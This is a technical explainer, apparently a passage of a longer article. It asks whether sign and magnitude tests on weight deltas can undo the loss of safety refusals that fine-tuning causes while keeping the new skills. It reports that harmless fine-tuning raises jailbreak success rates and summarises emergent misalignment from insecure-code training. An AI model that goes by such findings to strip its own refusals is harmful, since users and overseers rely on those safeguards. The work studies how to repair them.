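# Can sign and magnitude tests on model weights separate behaviours to keep from behaviours to remove?

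## What a parameter delta is and how sign and magnitude tests sort it

Sign tests and magnitude tests are rules for sorting a change to a neural network into parts to keep and parts to undo. They operate on the network's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers it multiplies and adds to turn a prompt into an answer. The developer of a modern language model sets its billions of weights by training it on large amounts of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Often somebody else then fine-tunes the model, which means training it again on a smaller set of examples to make it good at one job. Fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, and it usually affects other behaviours too.

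Fine-tuning on school mathematics can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, fine-tuned a small safety-trained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on GSM8K, a harmless collection of word problems with worked solutions. Accuracy on such problems rose from 58.2% to 68.4%, while the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell from 95.5% to 81.0%. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 19.8% to 7.3%, which was an improvement. The loss of safety does not always occur. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8% of harmful requests after the same mathematics training, but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers.

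Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples. Before fine-tuning, the models gave no unsafe answers on a benchmark of harmful prompts. Afterwards, the attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe answer) was as high as 85.7%.

A developer in this position wants to keep the model's mathematical skill and restore its refusals. One remedy is more safety training. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring attack success back to zero after the damage done by 100 examples. The remedy considered here requires no further training. It assumes that some of the weight changes produced the mathematical skill and others weakened the refusals, so a good enough sorting rule could undo only the harmful ones.

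### Changes to weights as vectors

A parameter delta is a model's weights after training minus its weights before training, with one number per weight. A positive entry means that training raised the weight. If the training was fine-tuning a base model on one task, the delta is called a task vector. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) defines another delta, the safety vector, as the weights of an aligned model minus those of an unaligned version produced by fine-tuning on harmful questions and answers. The safety vector therefore points from unsafe to safe, and its entries depend on the choice of harmful examples.

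Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA is a very common alternative that needs fewer computing resources. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes it as learning low-rank updates to selected weight matrices while leaving most of the model fixed. A low-rank update is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-32 update has about 262,000 trained numbers and yields a delta of nearly 16.8 million entries. Multiplying the thin matrices gives one number per weight, so a sign test works on a LoRA delta as it does on any other. But the entries are not independent. At rank one, each entry is a row number times a column number, so reversing the sign of one row number flips the sign of every entry in that row, and a rule that deletes entries one at a time ignores this structure.

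LoRA does not solve the refusal problem either. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, attacks on the model succeeded 85.7% of the time after full fine-tuning, 24.5% after LoRA on 100 examples, and 58.8% after LoRA on 5,000.

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow, flawed dataset can produce bad behaviour that doesn't resemble the training data at all. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained aligned models on code with security flaws and the models then behaved in toxic ways on general prompts. Secure code had no such effect, and neither did insecure code that the training data framed as educational. This makes it hard to cut out the bad part of a delta, because one has to know which behaviour to look for before checking that it has gone, and the insecure code gives little hint of it.

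### Task arithmetic

The practice of adding and subtracting such deltas goes back to Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Their recipe is a single line:

new weights = old weights + λ × task vector

The number λ sets the strength of the edit and was chosen on held-out data. Adding a task vector to the base model with λ equal to 1 gives back the fine-tuned model. Adding the sum of several task vectors gives a model with several skills. In image classification, models built from pairs of vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models, and the model built from all eight kept 91.2%.

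Subtracting a task vector from a model can reduce a behaviour. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues first fine-tuned it on abusive comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, rose from 16.4 to 16.9. Researchers have since tried subtraction to reduce untruthfulness, social bias and hallucination, according to *Task Vector Bases* (2025).

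*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the success of adding task vectors to an assumption that different tasks occupy nearly orthogonal sets of directions, so their vectors can be added without disturbing each other. It also warns that the analogy with ordinary vectors has limits, because a network is highly nonlinear and two changes together can produce behaviour that neither would suggest. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, gives a more exact account in which, under standard assumptions, a task vector approximates a gradient, the list of slopes that training follows downhill. On this account, the sign of an entry is the direction in which moving that one weight from its starting value, with every other weight held fixed, reduces the error on the task.

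### The TIES procedure

Task arithmetic adds or subtracts an entire vector. Sorting the individual changes within a vector came from work on merging, which builds one model by adding or averaging the task vectors of several. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-MERGING*, argued that plain averaging loses information in two ways. A large change from one model shrinks when averaged with small, unimportant changes from the others, and changes of opposite sign cancel. Their procedure has three steps.

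1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest entries by absolute size (the top 20% in their default recipe) and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the entries that survive. The sign of the sum is the elected sign, so the direction with the greater total magnitude wins, whatever the number of models on each side.
3. Merge. For each weight, average only the entries that carry the elected sign, ignoring the zeros. Multiply the result by a scaling factor λ and add it to the base model.

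Here is the procedure applied to two invented task vectors with four weights each, keeping the three largest entries of each vector and setting λ to 1.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A | +0.8 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Task vector B | −0.3 | −0.7 | +0.6 | +0.05 |
| A after trimming | +0.8 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.4 |
| B after trimming | −0.3 | −0.7 | +0.6 | 0 |
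| Sum | +0.5 | −1.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Elected sign | + | − | + | + |
| TIES result | +0.8 | −0.6 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Plain average of A and B | +0.25 | −0.6 | +0.35 | +0.225 |

The vectors have opposite signs only at weight 1. TIES drops B's −0.3 there and keeps A's full +0.8, whereas a plain average would give +0.25. This may make the model worse at task B, depending on how much B's behaviour relies on weight 1, which the table doesn't show.

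Wu and colleagues credit the TIES notion of interference as the inspiration for IRR, their safety method for repairing fine-tuned models, but IRR does not choose a sign for each weight by comparing magnitudes as TIES does. It compares the fine-tuning delta with the safety vector, weight by weight, and treats opposite signs as a threat to safety. Suppose A in the table is the delta from mathematics training and B is the safety vector. Their untrimmed entries have opposite signs only at weight 1, so the test flags A's change there for possible deletion, even though it is the largest change the mathematics training made. The TIES merge kept A's sign at that weight because A's entry was larger, whereas the safety test favours the safety vector's sign however small its entry is.

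Wu and colleagues hypothesise that weight changes with opposite signs damage safety. A repair needs to find functional conflict, in which one weight change makes the model worse at the behaviour that another was meant to produce, and this has to be established by measuring outputs. Signs can conflict without functional conflict. Yadav and colleagues found sign conflicts even among models fine-tuned on the same task, so two training runs can reach the same behaviour by moving the same weight in opposite directions.

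Signs do carry information. When Yadav and colleagues replaced the elected signs with those of a model trained jointly on all eleven of their language tasks, the merged model's average score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, compared with 73.1 for the jointly trained model. Most of the shortfall came from having the wrong signs. But the right signs came from joint training on every task, which merging is meant to avoid, and electing signs by total magnitude recovered only some of them.

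### Magnitude tests and Fisher importance

A magnitude test keeps or removes changes according to their size. The trimming step of TIES is the simplest example, and Yadav and colleagues had good grounds for it: keeping only the top 20% of entries left average performance about where it was with all of them. They also tried reversing signs at random. The more of the largest 20% or 30% of entries they reversed, the further performance fell, while reversing the remaining small entries made little difference. (The models in the reversal experiment used a light form of fine-tuning that learns scaling factors for a network's internal signals, so the result may not carry over exactly to full weight changes.)

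These experiments measured each task vector on its own task, and they show that large changes matter to the behaviour the training was for. A developer worried about refusals needs to know which changes matter to a different behaviour that the training data didn't cover, and the size of a change doesn't indicate that. A small change to a weight that strongly affects refusals may do more harm than a large change to a weight that barely affects them.

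Hence the importance score. Fisher importance estimates how strongly a small change in a weight alters the model's output distribution on chosen prompts. For weight number i it is

Fᵢ = average over prompts x and answers y of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

For a prompt x and an answer y drawn from the model's own distribution, p(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. The derivative measures how fast the logarithm of this probability changes as the weight θᵢ changes. Squaring the derivative makes increases and decreases both count, and averaging the squares over many prompts and answers gives the weight's score. A small change to a high-scoring weight noticeably changes what the model outputs on those prompts.

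The choice of prompts determines what the score measures. Wu and colleagues use harmful questions paired with refusals that the aligned model generates, so their score measures a weight's importance for refusing. The same formula applied to word problems would measure importance for mathematics, and a weight can score high on both.

Fisher importance also gives a principled way to weight the size of each change. For a small delta δ, the output distribution shifts by roughly half the sum of Fᵢ × δᵢ² over all the weights, so an importance-weighted magnitude test can rank changes by that product. If weight 1 in the table has close to zero importance for refusals, its flagged change of +0.8 barely affects them, and a test that combines sign with importance will leave the change in place.

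Squaring removes the direction, so a high score shows that moving the weight would change the refusals but not whether the change would be for better or worse. This gives a safety method reason to add a sign test. The score is also limited by using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. The complete matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, far too many to store for a model with billions of them. The usual shortcut is to keep only the diagonal, one number per weight, which amounts to assuming that weights act independently near their current values, as *SLE-FNO* (2026) explains in its account of methods against forgetting. Suppose the output depends only on the difference between two weights. Raising both by the same amount changes nothing, but each has a high diagonal score, so an importance-weighted test would count the joint change as a large disturbance.

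Many implementations use the answers in the dataset instead of sampling them from the model, a shortcut called the empirical Fisher. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) finds that the most common way of computing the score in research on forgetting is even cruder. Fisher importance scores from two papers may therefore rank the weights differently.

### What it takes to separate two behaviours

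Call the behaviour that an edit should preserve the keep behaviour, and the one that it should delete the remove behaviour. For the developer above these are solving word problems and complying with harmful requests. A test separates them if deleting the entries that it flags meets three conditions:

- the remove behaviour goes away;
- the keep behaviour stays;
- the edit does better on both counts than deleting equally many entries at random.

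Each condition rules out a trivial way to succeed. Removal alone is easy, since a broken model does nothing objectionable. When Ilharco and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 unlearn toxicity by training it to increase its error, toxic outputs fell to 0.0%, but perplexity rose above ten billion. Deleting the whole mathematics delta is less drastic and equally useless, because refusals return to 95.5% but accuracy also returns to 58.2%.

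The threshold for how much of the keep behaviour must survive is a choice, and it can hide a large loss. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) scores subtraction by how far accuracy on the target task falls while the model retains at least 95% of its performance on a control task. That rule is sensible for a skill the model already had. In the mathematics example, however, it would allow accuracy to fall from 68.4% to 65.0%, which is a third of the gain from fine-tuning. For a newly taught skill, the threshold should apply to the gain.

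Random deletion is a demanding baseline because deleting any entry of the delta returns a weight to its value in the safety-trained model, so deleting enough entries, whichever they are, will bring the refusals back. A sign test that restores safety by deleting half the delta therefore shows little unless it is compared with deleting a random half. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) makes this kind of comparison for factual knowledge, with the same number of parameters in its random and targeted selections. Even an equal count may not be enough. If the flagged entries are larger than average, deleting them undoes more of the fine-tuning than deleting the same number at random, and any advantage may come from the extra amount. Ilharco and colleagues addressed this by giving their random vector the same magnitude as the task vector in every layer, so that a difference in effect would come from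 the vector's direction. In their largest image model, subtracting the task vectors lowered accuracy on the target tasks by 45.8 points on average, compared with 3.9 for the random vector, while both lowered accuracy on the control task by 2.6 points.

A test can be good for one purpose and poor for another, and researchers do not always specify which purpose they mean. One purpose is to describe a conflict, which a sign test does correctly if the changes it flags are the ones that weakened the refusals. Researchers can check this by restoring those weights and measuring the outputs.

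A developer would also like to predict from the amount of conflict whether a model will turn out unsafe, but this is harder. An experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests caution, although it compared the gradients of training examples, not the signs of finished deltas. They used two published methods to rank Alpaca examples by their conflict with safety, then fine-tuned on the 100 with the least conflict. In five of six comparisons, this data did less damage than 100 random examples, with attack success of 54.2% against 83.0% in one case. But attack success after low-conflict fine-tuning was at least 52% in all six, so low conflict did not mean the model was safe. A developer who released the model because of a low conflict score would have had false assurance, because the weight-level check would have indicated that the model was safe when its behaviour was not. Wu and colleagues similarly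 warn that users may mistakenly believe models repaired with their method are completely safe.

A test may correctly describe a conflict and still not support an edit, if the flagged weight helps the mathematics as much as it harms the refusals. An edit can also succeed even if the test did not find the right weights. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that make models forget chosen knowledge, cites studies by Hase, Lee and their colleagues in which an edit's success was not causally related to whether it targeted the parameters that localization methods had picked out. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the test found the right weights. Checking the flagged weights against a different attribution method does not help much either, since that measures only whether the two methods agree. *LACUNA* avoids this problem by fixing which parameters will store a piece of knowledge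 before the model sees the data. A released chat model has no such record of where its refusals are, so claims about its weights have to be checked against how it responds to prompts.

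## What matching signs imply about behaviour in theory

Algebra gives the exact relation between matching signs and matching behaviour for a linear unit, which is one small part of a network. The unit's output is w·x, the sum of each input xᵢ multiplied by its weight wᵢ. Each row of a weight matrix is such a unit. A language model has millions of them, with nonlinear steps in between, but a rule that fails on a single linear unit is not guaranteed to hold for the whole model.

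### From signs to outputs

Let s hold the safety vector's entries for one unit, and let u hold the entries of a fine-tuning delta. On an input x, adding s moves the unit's output by s·x and adding u moves it by u·x. If the product of these two movements is positive, they push the output the same way. If it is negative, the fine-tuning works against the safety vector on that input. The average over inputs, which can be called the functional agreement, is

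E[(s·x)(u·x)] = sᵀΣu = the sum over all pairs i, j of sᵢ × Σᵢⱼ × uⱼ

Here Σ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs, and its entry Σᵢⱼ is the average of xᵢ times xⱼ.

The terms with i = j have the form sᵢuᵢΣᵢᵢ. Since Σᵢᵢ is an average of squares, it can't be negative, so each of these terms has the sign of sᵢuᵢ. A sign test checks this sign. The remaining terms pair the safety vector's entry on one weight with the fine-tuning entry on a different weight, and a sign test doesn't check them. They vanish when Σ is diagonal, meaning that the product of any two different inputs averages zero. So if every sign agrees and Σ is diagonal, the functional agreement cannot be negative. If inputs are correlated, it can be negative even when every sign agrees.

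Take a safety vector s = (2, 1) and a fine-tuning update u = (1, 4), which agree in sign on both weights. On the input x = (1, −1), s·x is 1 and u·x is −3, so the fine-tuning more than reverses the safety vector's effect on the output. How much this matters depends on how often such inputs occur. If each entry of x is +1 or −1 at random, the product (s·x)(u·x) is −3 when the entries have opposite signs and +15 when they match. The average is +6, even though the two vectors conflict on half of the inputs. If the entries tend to have opposite signs, the average can be negative too. With Σ₁₁ and Σ₂₂ equal to 1, it is 6 + 9Σ₁₂, which is below zero when Σ₁₂ is less than −2/3.

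Weights with matching signs can produce outputs of opposite sign even when no input is negative. For example, s = (2, −1) and u = (1, −4) have matching signs, but the input (1, 1) again gives outputs of 1 and −3.

A sign test can also give a false positive. Let s = (2, 0.1) and u = (0.5, −3). The test flags the second weight because +0.1 and −3 have opposite signs. Suppose harmful requests always produce the input (1, 0), so they use only the first weight, where the two changes agree. Deleting the −3 then has no effect on refusals. If word problems produce the input (0, 1), the deletion removes everything the fine-tuning taught this unit about them.

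The small size of that 0.1 suggests that the safety data barely used that weight, but a sign test ignores size. In a linear layer, the gradient for a unit's weights is a coefficient times the unit's input. *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove that each unit's task vector is approximately a weighted sum of its training inputs, provided that fine-tuning is short and its steps are small. A weight that the safety data barely used will therefore have a small entry in the safety vector. An entry can also be small because the contributions from different examples cancel. Even so, the paper's merging method, which uses task vectors in place of the missing training inputs, beat earlier methods that need no data by 10.9% on average.

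Σ also depends on the prompts. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) fine-tuned models separately on code, mathematics, safety and other tasks, then added the task vectors in pairs. They predicted each merged model's next-token probabilities assuming the two vectors act independently, and measured how far the actual probabilities departed from the prediction, as a share of the merged model's total movement from the base. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this share was 6.0 points larger for code plus safety than for code plus mathematics on code prompts. On mathematics prompts, the difference was 0.1 points. In the 7B model, the differences were 9.5 and 2.0 points. The share measures interaction, which may or may not be harmful. But each merged model had the same weights for both kinds of prompt, so any sign test would have returned the same result for both.

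### The choice of coordinates

The same network can be written in different coordinates, and a sign test can give a different result in each. For example, the deltas s = (1, 1) and u = (3, −1) to a unit's two weights have opposite signs on the second weight. Rotating both the signal from the previous layer and the unit's weights by about 37 degrees leaves the output the same for every prompt, because the two rotations cancel. But the deltas become (0.2, 1.4) and (3, 1), whose signs match on both weights. The functional agreement sᵀΣu does not change, because Σ rotates along with the deltas.

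How far a real model allows this depends on the component. Each layer of a transformer reads from a running list of numbers called the residual stream and adds its result to it. *QuaRot* (2024) describes a theorem by Ashkboos and colleagues that one can rotate this stream without changing the model's output. Many current models normalise the stream with RMSNorm, which divides it by its length, and a rotation leaves length unchanged. *ARO* (2026) explains that one must apply the rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The rotation cancels before the signal reaches the nonlinear steps inside a layer, so it doesn't affect them.

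RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain, so one can rotate the coordinates only after folding the gains into the neighbouring weights. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains stay in place, the only permitted changes of coordinates, with rare exceptions, are reorderings and sign flips. LayerNorm, an older alternative, also subtracts the mean, which rules out flipping the signs of some coordinates and not others. But *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one can rewrite a LayerNorm model in RMSNorm form.

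Other components have their own rules, which Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, set out. The neurons of a feed-forward layer pass through a nonlinear function one at a time, so with the common GELU function one can only reorder them. Inside an attention head, only two products of matrices affect the output, queries with keys and values with outputs. Any invertible map that cancels within a product is allowed, including stretches and shears. (Many models rotate queries and keys according to word position, which reduces the freedom there but not between values and outputs.)

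| Part of the transformer | Permitted changes of coordinates | Can the share of sign disagreements change? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, RMSNorm with gains in place | Reorderings and sign flips | No |
| Residual stream, gains folded into other weights | Any rotation or reflection | Yes |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm as stored | Reorderings and one overall sign flip | No |
| Feed-forward neurons with GELU | Reorderings | No |
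| Inside an attention head | Invertible maps | Yes |

Reorderings and sign flips are harmless here because they affect both deltas equally: if both entries change sign, they still agree or still disagree.

A safety test that gives different answers for a model and its rotated copy is partly measuring how the weights are stored. *QuaRot* uses such rotations in practice to compress models to four-bit numbers. Sign tests might still work on the unrotated model if behaviours line up with the coordinates that training produced, which the gains and neurons distinguish from other coordinates. That is an empirical claim about trained networks, and it looks doubtful if networks store more features than they have neurons.

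Sign flips matter when the safety vector comes from another model. Sweeney took a LoRA update that gave Qwen2.5-1.5B an accuracy of 0.945 at classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and moved it to a copy of the model with reordered and sign-flipped coordinates. The update scored 0.944 there when it was reordered and sign-flipped to match, but only 0.523, about the same as having no update, when it was reordered without the sign flips. In the families Sweeney examined, models fine-tuned from the same base kept at least 96.2% of their coordinates, so a developer should compute the safety vector from the same base model as the delta under test.

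### How much disagreement chance produces

Two unrelated deltas disagree in sign on about half of their weights, because each pair of signs is like two coin tosses. If the delta from mathematics training and the safety vector disagree in sign on 50% of the weights, that is therefore no evidence that they conflict.

When the deltas are related, the share depends on the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. If the paired entries follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero and the deltas have cosine c, the expected share of disagreements is

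arccos(c) / π

This is the angle between the deltas as a fraction of a half-turn.

| Cosine | Share of weights with opposite signs |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 53.2% |
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 46.8% |
| 0.3 | 40.3% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% |
| 0.9 | 14.4% |

Real deltas are not exactly Gaussian, but the table gives a sense of scale. Even at a cosine of 0.5, which is a strong relation between two vectors with millions of entries, a third of the weights have opposite signs. Statistical significance is of little use here because a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has so many entries that chance moves the share of opposite signs by only about 0.01 percentage points. A share of 46.8% would therefore be overwhelmingly significant even though the deltas are nearly perpendicular.

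A rule that deletes every disagreeing entry would thus delete half of an update that has nothing to do with safety. It would also create agreement where none existed. If s and u are independent and Gaussian, deleting the entries of u that oppose s raises the cosine between them from 0 to about 0.45, because the average product per weight becomes 1/π and the length of u is multiplied by √½. The score improves for any pair of deltas, so a developer who reruns the sign test after the edit and finds no disagreement learns only that the deletion ran correctly.

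### Slope and curvature

So far the question has been whether two changes push the output the same way. A developer also needs to know how much a change harms a behaviour. Training measures this with a loss, a number that rises as the model gets worse. For a small change e to the weights θ,

L(θ + e) ≈ L(θ) + g·e + ½eᵀHe

where g is the gradient, or slope, and H is the matrix of curvatures. Reversing e reverses the slope term and leaves the curvature term as it was.

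For the behaviour to keep, solving word problems, fine-tuning has brought the loss close to a minimum, where the slope is zero. Deleting part of the delta therefore raises the loss by the curvature term alone, and the Fisher matrix F for mathematics prompts is a reasonable approximation to H. If F is diagonal, the increase is half the sum of Fᵢeᵢ², which doesn't depend on the sign of any entry, so deleting a change of +0.3 raises the loss exactly as much as deleting a change of −0.3 on the same weight.

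If F is not diagonal, the relative signs of the weight changes matter. Suppose F is a 2×2 matrix with diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of −0.9. Then ½ΔᵀFΔ is 4.9 for a change Δ of (1, 4) and for its reverse, (−1, −4), but 12.1 for (1, −4). None of these values depends on the signs of the safety vector.

Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, proves an exact result for a network with fixed features and a final linear layer trained with squared error. If the weights were optimal for the old task, learning a new one raises the old task's loss by exactly ½ΔᵀΣΔ, where Δ is the change in weights and Σ is the second-moment matrix of the old task's features. The old task's loss stays the same if and only if Δ produces zero output on all of those features. Ordinary perpendicularity of task vectors is the right criterion only when Σ is a multiple of the identity,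 which means the features are uncorrelated and equally strong. In a test on rotated digit images, merging with the correct Σ reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for separately trained models.

An update can rarely avoid the old task's features completely. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) found that the internal features of samples in RoBERTa-large, a language model, typically span every available direction, so a second update can reduce its effect on them but generally can't eliminate it. Predictions that assume fixed curvature are also rough in deep networks, where Störk's correlated only about 0.4 with the actual damage. The exact formula needs the curvature averaged along the whole path from the old weights to the new ones.

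The same expansion applies to refusals, starting from the safety-trained model before mathematics fine-tuning. If safety training reached an optimum for refusals, the damage from the mathematics delta u is ½uᵀFu, with F computed on harmful requests. Reversing the whole delta would do the same damage, so a delta that points along the safety vector is no safer than one that points against it. This contradicts the premise of the sign test. If F is also diagonal, deleting any entry of u reduces the damage by ½Fᵢuᵢ², whether or not that entry opposes the safety vector.

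Under these assumptions, the importance-weighted magnitude test repairs the most for a fixed number of deletions, because it ranks the weights by Fᵢuᵢ², their curvature-weighted size. For a given loss of mathematical skill, the most repair comes from deleting where the ratio of Fisher importance for refusals to Fisher importance for mathematics is highest. The size of the change cancels out of that ratio. This ranking needs both importance scores, but the score that Wu and colleagues use covers only refusals.

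The sign of a weight change becomes useful when safety training stopped short of an optimum. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did not refuse every harmful request even before its mathematics training, so it probably had some slope left. Slope also appears once training moves the weights away from an optimum. For a small enough change, the slope term outweighs the curvature term, because halving the change halves the slope term but quarters the curvature term. An entry of u then harms refusals if it moves its weight uphill. The safety vector can indicate which direction is uphill, provided its signs match the downhill direction.

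How well the signs match depends on how the developer made the vector. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino et al., 2025) proves that after one epoch of full-batch gradient descent, which is a single step computed on all the training data, a task vector equals the negative gradient times the step size. A safety vector made by taking one such step on harmful answers would have exactly the signs of the slope for those answers. Further epochs add an error that depends on curvature. This error was moderate on image tasks, where gradients in the first five epochs kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient.

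The proof does not cover Adam, a common optimiser. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so the size of an entry no longer shows how steep the slope was. The slope also describes the model at its safety-trained weights, which have changed by the end of the mathematics training.

A sign test should therefore work best when the delta is small, the safety behaviour still has room to improve, the safety vector comes from brief training on similar prompts, and the inputs are nearly uncorrelated. When refusals are close to their optimum, only size weighted by curvature should help.

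### Theorems on adding and subtracting task vectors

Published theory also identifies conditions under which adding or subtracting whole task vectors works. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) calls the key condition weight disentanglement, meaning that each task vector changes the model's output only on its own task's inputs. This definition assumes that no input belongs to two tasks. Mathematics and safety mostly satisfy that assumption, but a request to calculate a lethal dose belongs to both.

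Disentanglement is easier to analyse if we treat the output as changing in proportion to changes in the weights. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, show that under this approximation, task j has no effect on task t exactly when τⱼ·J(x) = 0 for every input x of task t. Here τⱼ is the task vector and J(x) lists how fast the output changes with each weight. For a linear unit, J(x) is x, so this is Störk's condition. The dot product is a sum over all the weights, in which entries of either sign can cancel. Liu and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the two tasks rely on separate features, and that this guarantee fails if they share some.

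Real networks follow the approximation only loosely. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced fine-tuned image models with their linear approximations, accuracy on individual tasks dropped significantly. But training the linear approximation from the start made subtraction more precise. In their smallest model, subtracting an ordinary task vector cut accuracy on the target task from 48.4% to 24.0%, while subtracting one from linearised training cut it to 10.9%. Accuracy on a control task was almost the same after either subtraction.

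*Task Vector Bases* gives bounds for adding and subtracting task vectors that don't require linearity. They assume that every fine-tuned model sits at an optimum, that the task vectors have limited length, that the loss is smooth nearby, and that the merging coefficients are non-negative and sum to one. The bound on the damage from subtraction grows with the largest absolute inner product between task vectors, so it doesn't depend on whether the vectors point in similar or opposing directions. The bounds are loose. Even for perpendicular vectors, the subtraction bound allows damage well above zero, and the guarantee for addition is no better than the one for leaving the base model unchanged.

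*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives sharper results for a much simpler model, a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each task is a two-way classification in which one pattern signals one class and the opposite pattern signals the other. The dot product α of two tasks' patterns measures their relation. It is positive for aligned tasks, zero for unrelated ones and negative for contradictory ones. The edited model is the base model plus the first task vector plus λ times the second.

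The theorems guarantee that one model can do both tasks if α is zero or positive and λ is at least about 1 − α. They guarantee that the model keeps the first task and fails the second if the tasks are unrelated and λ is zero or negative, or if the tasks are contradictory and λ is in a certain negative range. If the tasks are aligned, a λ that keeps only the first task exists only when the alignment is weak. At λ = 0, the model fails the second task only because it never learned it, which is easier to achieve than removing a behaviour it already has.

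Li and colleagues tested this by training an image model to tell odd digits from even ones. They coloured the digits so that colour was a clue to the answer in the same way in both datasets, in opposite ways, or in only one dataset. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Relation between the tasks | Best λ for removing task 2 | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
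| Unrelated | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Aligned | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Contradictory | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

When the two tasks were aligned, no setting removed the second while keeping the first. Following a user's instructions and complying with a harmful request may well be aligned in this sense. If they are, the developer can't use subtraction to remove harmful compliance without also losing much of the model's instruction-following.

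The same paper offers some support for magnitude tests. In the simplified model, a constant fraction of the rows in one part of the task vector are large and the rest are much smaller, and deleting the small rows preserves all the guarantees. The proof covers whole rows, each belonging to one neuron, and does not extend to individual weights. The theorems also depend on the sign of α, which describes the relation between two tasks, not between two weight entries. Li and colleagues estimated α in the digit experiment by running both fine-tuned models on test images and comparing their outputs.

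## How training can carry an update into safety-relevant directions

Fine-tuning takes many steps, and the gradient changes after each one, but the formulas so far assume a single small step away from the safety-trained weights. Even if the first gradient is perpendicular to every direction that matters for refusals, later gradients could turn towards those directions. According to a theory of alignment instability published in February 2026, this happens systematically, so a perpendicular first gradient gives developers false reassurance.

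### Why random updates would be harmless

The instability theory begins with a null model in which fine-tuning moves the weights in a random direction. The loss of safety is ½ΔᵀFΔ, as in the previous section, with the Fisher matrix F computed on safety prompts. If only d of the n directions have much curvature, an average of d/n of a random move's squared length lies in them. With 1,000 such directions and 3 billion weights, that fraction is one in three million.

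Real updates aren't random in this sense. Guo and colleagues made refusals collapse by fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, whereas random updates would almost never weaken refusals.

The simplest explanation is that the update already overlaps with the sensitive directions at the first training step. Displacement in those directions then grows in proportion to training time t, and the harm grows as t². The theory is mainly about the less obvious case, where the update has almost no overlap with them at first.

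### The Alignment Instability Condition

The theory applies to models that meet a three-part condition:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** The safety Fisher matrix has d large eigenvalues, and the rest add up to almost nothing. Only movement in those d directions does much harm.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions.
- **Curvature coupling.** Moving along that gradient changes the gradient itself, and the change has a substantial component in the sensitive directions.

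The derivation uses gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, in which the weights always move with velocity −g, where g is the current gradient of the fine-tuning loss. After a short time t they have moved by about −tg. This movement changes the gradient by −tHg, where H is the matrix of curvatures of the fine-tuning loss. The velocity is now −g + tHg, and adding up the velocity over time gives the displacement:

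θ(t) − θ(0) = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms in t³ and higher

In the sensitive directions, initial orthogonality removes the first term and leaves ½t²v, where v is the part of Hg that lies in those directions. Substituting this into the quadratic formula for harm gives ⅛t⁴vᵀFv. Curvature coupling requires vᵀFv to be at least some positive number γ², so the harm grows at least as fast as γ²t⁴/8, which is the quartic law. Doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16, compared with 4 when the update overlaps the sensitive directions from the start.

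An example with two weights is enough to show the effect. Let a be a weight that the task uses and b a weight that refusals depend on, both measured from their starting values. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −a − ab, so training raises a at the rate 1 + b and b at the rate a. Because a starts at zero, training initially doesn't move b. Let the harm to refusals be 100b².

| Training time | a | b | Harm |
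|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.081 | 0.66 |

The harm rises about sixteenfold with each doubling of training time. Even at time 0.4, the cosine between the whole update and the sensitive direction is only 0.19, so the update would seem to have little to do with safety if judged by angle alone.

### What the proof establishes

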